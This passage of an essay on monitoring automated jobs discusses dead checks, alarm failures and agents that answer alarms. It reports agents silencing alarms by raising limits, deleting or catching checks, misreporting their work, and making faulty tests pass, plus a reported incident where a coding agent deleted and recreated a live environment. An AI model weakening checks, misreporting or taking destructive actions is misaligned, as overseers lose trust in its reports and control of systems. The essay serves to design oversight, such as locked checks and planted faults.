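    exec(program)                     # a failed check raises an exception
    passed += 1
```

Running an empty program raises no exception, so all 67 checks passed. The mistake in this version is a default value, as it was with the exchange rate of 1.0. If the second line had been `program = check["code"]`, Python would have raised an exception at the first faulty check.

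A routine for new checks exposed them. Whoever adds a check must deliberately break the thing it protects, confirm that the check raises an alarm, and then undo the damage. The routine also exposed checks that searched the system's files for a certain phrase and always found it, because the phrase appeared in the check itself.

The alarms in Wu's system also failed in other ways:

- A summary counted the checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it reported that every rule held while some checks were not working at all.
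- A program that watched the rest of the system crashed on badly encoded text and stayed down for seven days, because nothing was watching it.
- During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked one, including on the emergency channel. Another program wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the service worked.

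A check that passed its test when it was added can stop working later. Wu's watching program therefore updates a file regularly, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. The invoice job could similarly send a short signal to the monitoring system after every successful run, and the system could alert the overseer if no signal arrives by 7 a.m. This would also catch a job that never started, which happened to Wu when nobody added a finished program to the schedule. The overseer would still receive no messages on a normal day, because the signal goes only to the monitoring system.

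An alarm must not depend on the thing it monitors. If the invoice job and its alerts use the same mail server, a mail failure stops both the invoices and the alerts. Wu now sends alerts about the assistant's message gateway through a different channel.

The average effect of dead checks understates the risk from faults that only a dead check covers. If 8% of checks are dead and the others catch 95% of faults, the average *q* falls only from 0.95 to 0.87. With a 20% monthly chance of a fault, the chance of a fault in a silent month then rises from 1% to 3%. But for a fault that only a dead check covers, silence is no evidence, and the chance remains 20%.

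Even working checks mostly guard against known problems. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not fully have caught any of them in advance, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. The first result partly reflects how the incidents were chosen, because Wu studied only those that had slipped past the checks. Wu and the coding agent that helped build the system also classified the incidents themselves. The 67 empty checks are still a strong reason to test checks by breaking things on purpose, since watching them pass would never have exposed the problem.

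### Agents that answer alarms

If people cannot keep up with the alarms, the obvious step is to let agents respond to them first. This already happens to some extent. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that had made the faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. The study does not show who noticed the faults, and a person may have asked for each repair.

An agent told to clear an alarm can do so in several ways. Suppose the bank starts quoting dollars per 100 euros, so it sends 110, and the invoice job's plausibility check raises an alarm every night.

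| What the agent does | Does the alarm stop? | Are the invoices right? |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the new figure by 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Raises the check's upper limit to 200 | Yes | No |
| Deletes the check | Yes | No |
| Catches the check's exception and uses a rate of 1.0 | Yes | No |

An overseer who looks only at the number of open alarms cannot tell these apart, and the agent's own report may not help, because agents often misreport their work. It is unclear how often agents weaken a check in response to a real alarm. The closest evidence comes from coding benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench, where agents often disobeyed instructions to make a faulty test pass.

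An agent can also disable an alarm by accident. In Wu's system, an agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md after dealing with an alert. It treated the file as a notepad, but it was a control file. Any text in it acted as an instruction for the assistant to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed that code before sending the message. Users got no replies for 13 hours. Wu's system now intercepts any model's attempt to write to such files.

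Speed can make matters worse. Wu reports that an AI collaborator tends to match symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly, and describes five successive "fixes" for a problem that only required copying one file. The project therefore requires a full account of the causes before anyone changes code.

In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent reportedly caused an outage while trying to fix a problem. Engineers had let the agent, Kiro, change a tool that shows AWS customers their costs. According to the Financial Times report that Orosz quotes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", The Stack reports. Amazon says that misconfigured access controls can cause such incidents with any tool, and that it received no customer inquiries about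 this one. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Alarms can also mislead an agent that reads them. In one of Wu's incidents, error messages leaked into the material for a nightly summary. The language model that wrote the summary turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The main fix was to send error messages to a separate channel, so that the model could no longer mistake them for data.

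These cases suggest giving an agent wide freedom to investigate an alarm but much less freedom to change things. It can read logs and propose a repair, but it cannot edit the checks, their limits or the alarm history. Before accepting a repair, the harness should run the job on the input that caused the alarm and compare the resulting invoices with correct ones. It should then break the job on purpose to confirm that the check still works. An alarm that returns after two repairs should go to a person.

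Faulty checks cause many alarms, and locking the checks makes them harder to fix. If 100 of 104 alarms are false, the right repair is often to change the limit. The agent can propose a new limit and show which past alarms it would have prevented and which real faults it would have missed, but the change should require the overseer's approval.

An agent that only sorts the alarms can save people a lot of work. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the 100 false alarms each night but also, by mistake, 10% of the 4 real ones. People then receive about 14 alarms a night, which take 3.4 hours to check instead of 26. But about every two and a half days, the agent dismisses a real fault with a note that it was harmless.

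Spot checks would rarely reveal this. If the overseer re-examined five of the roughly 90 dismissed alarms every day, they would find a wrongly dismissed one about once every 45 days. Planting faults on purpose works much better here too. If the overseer plants one realistic fault a day in a copy of a service and the agent misses 10% of them, about three misses will show up in the first month. The agent must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, or it may handle the planted ones more carefully.
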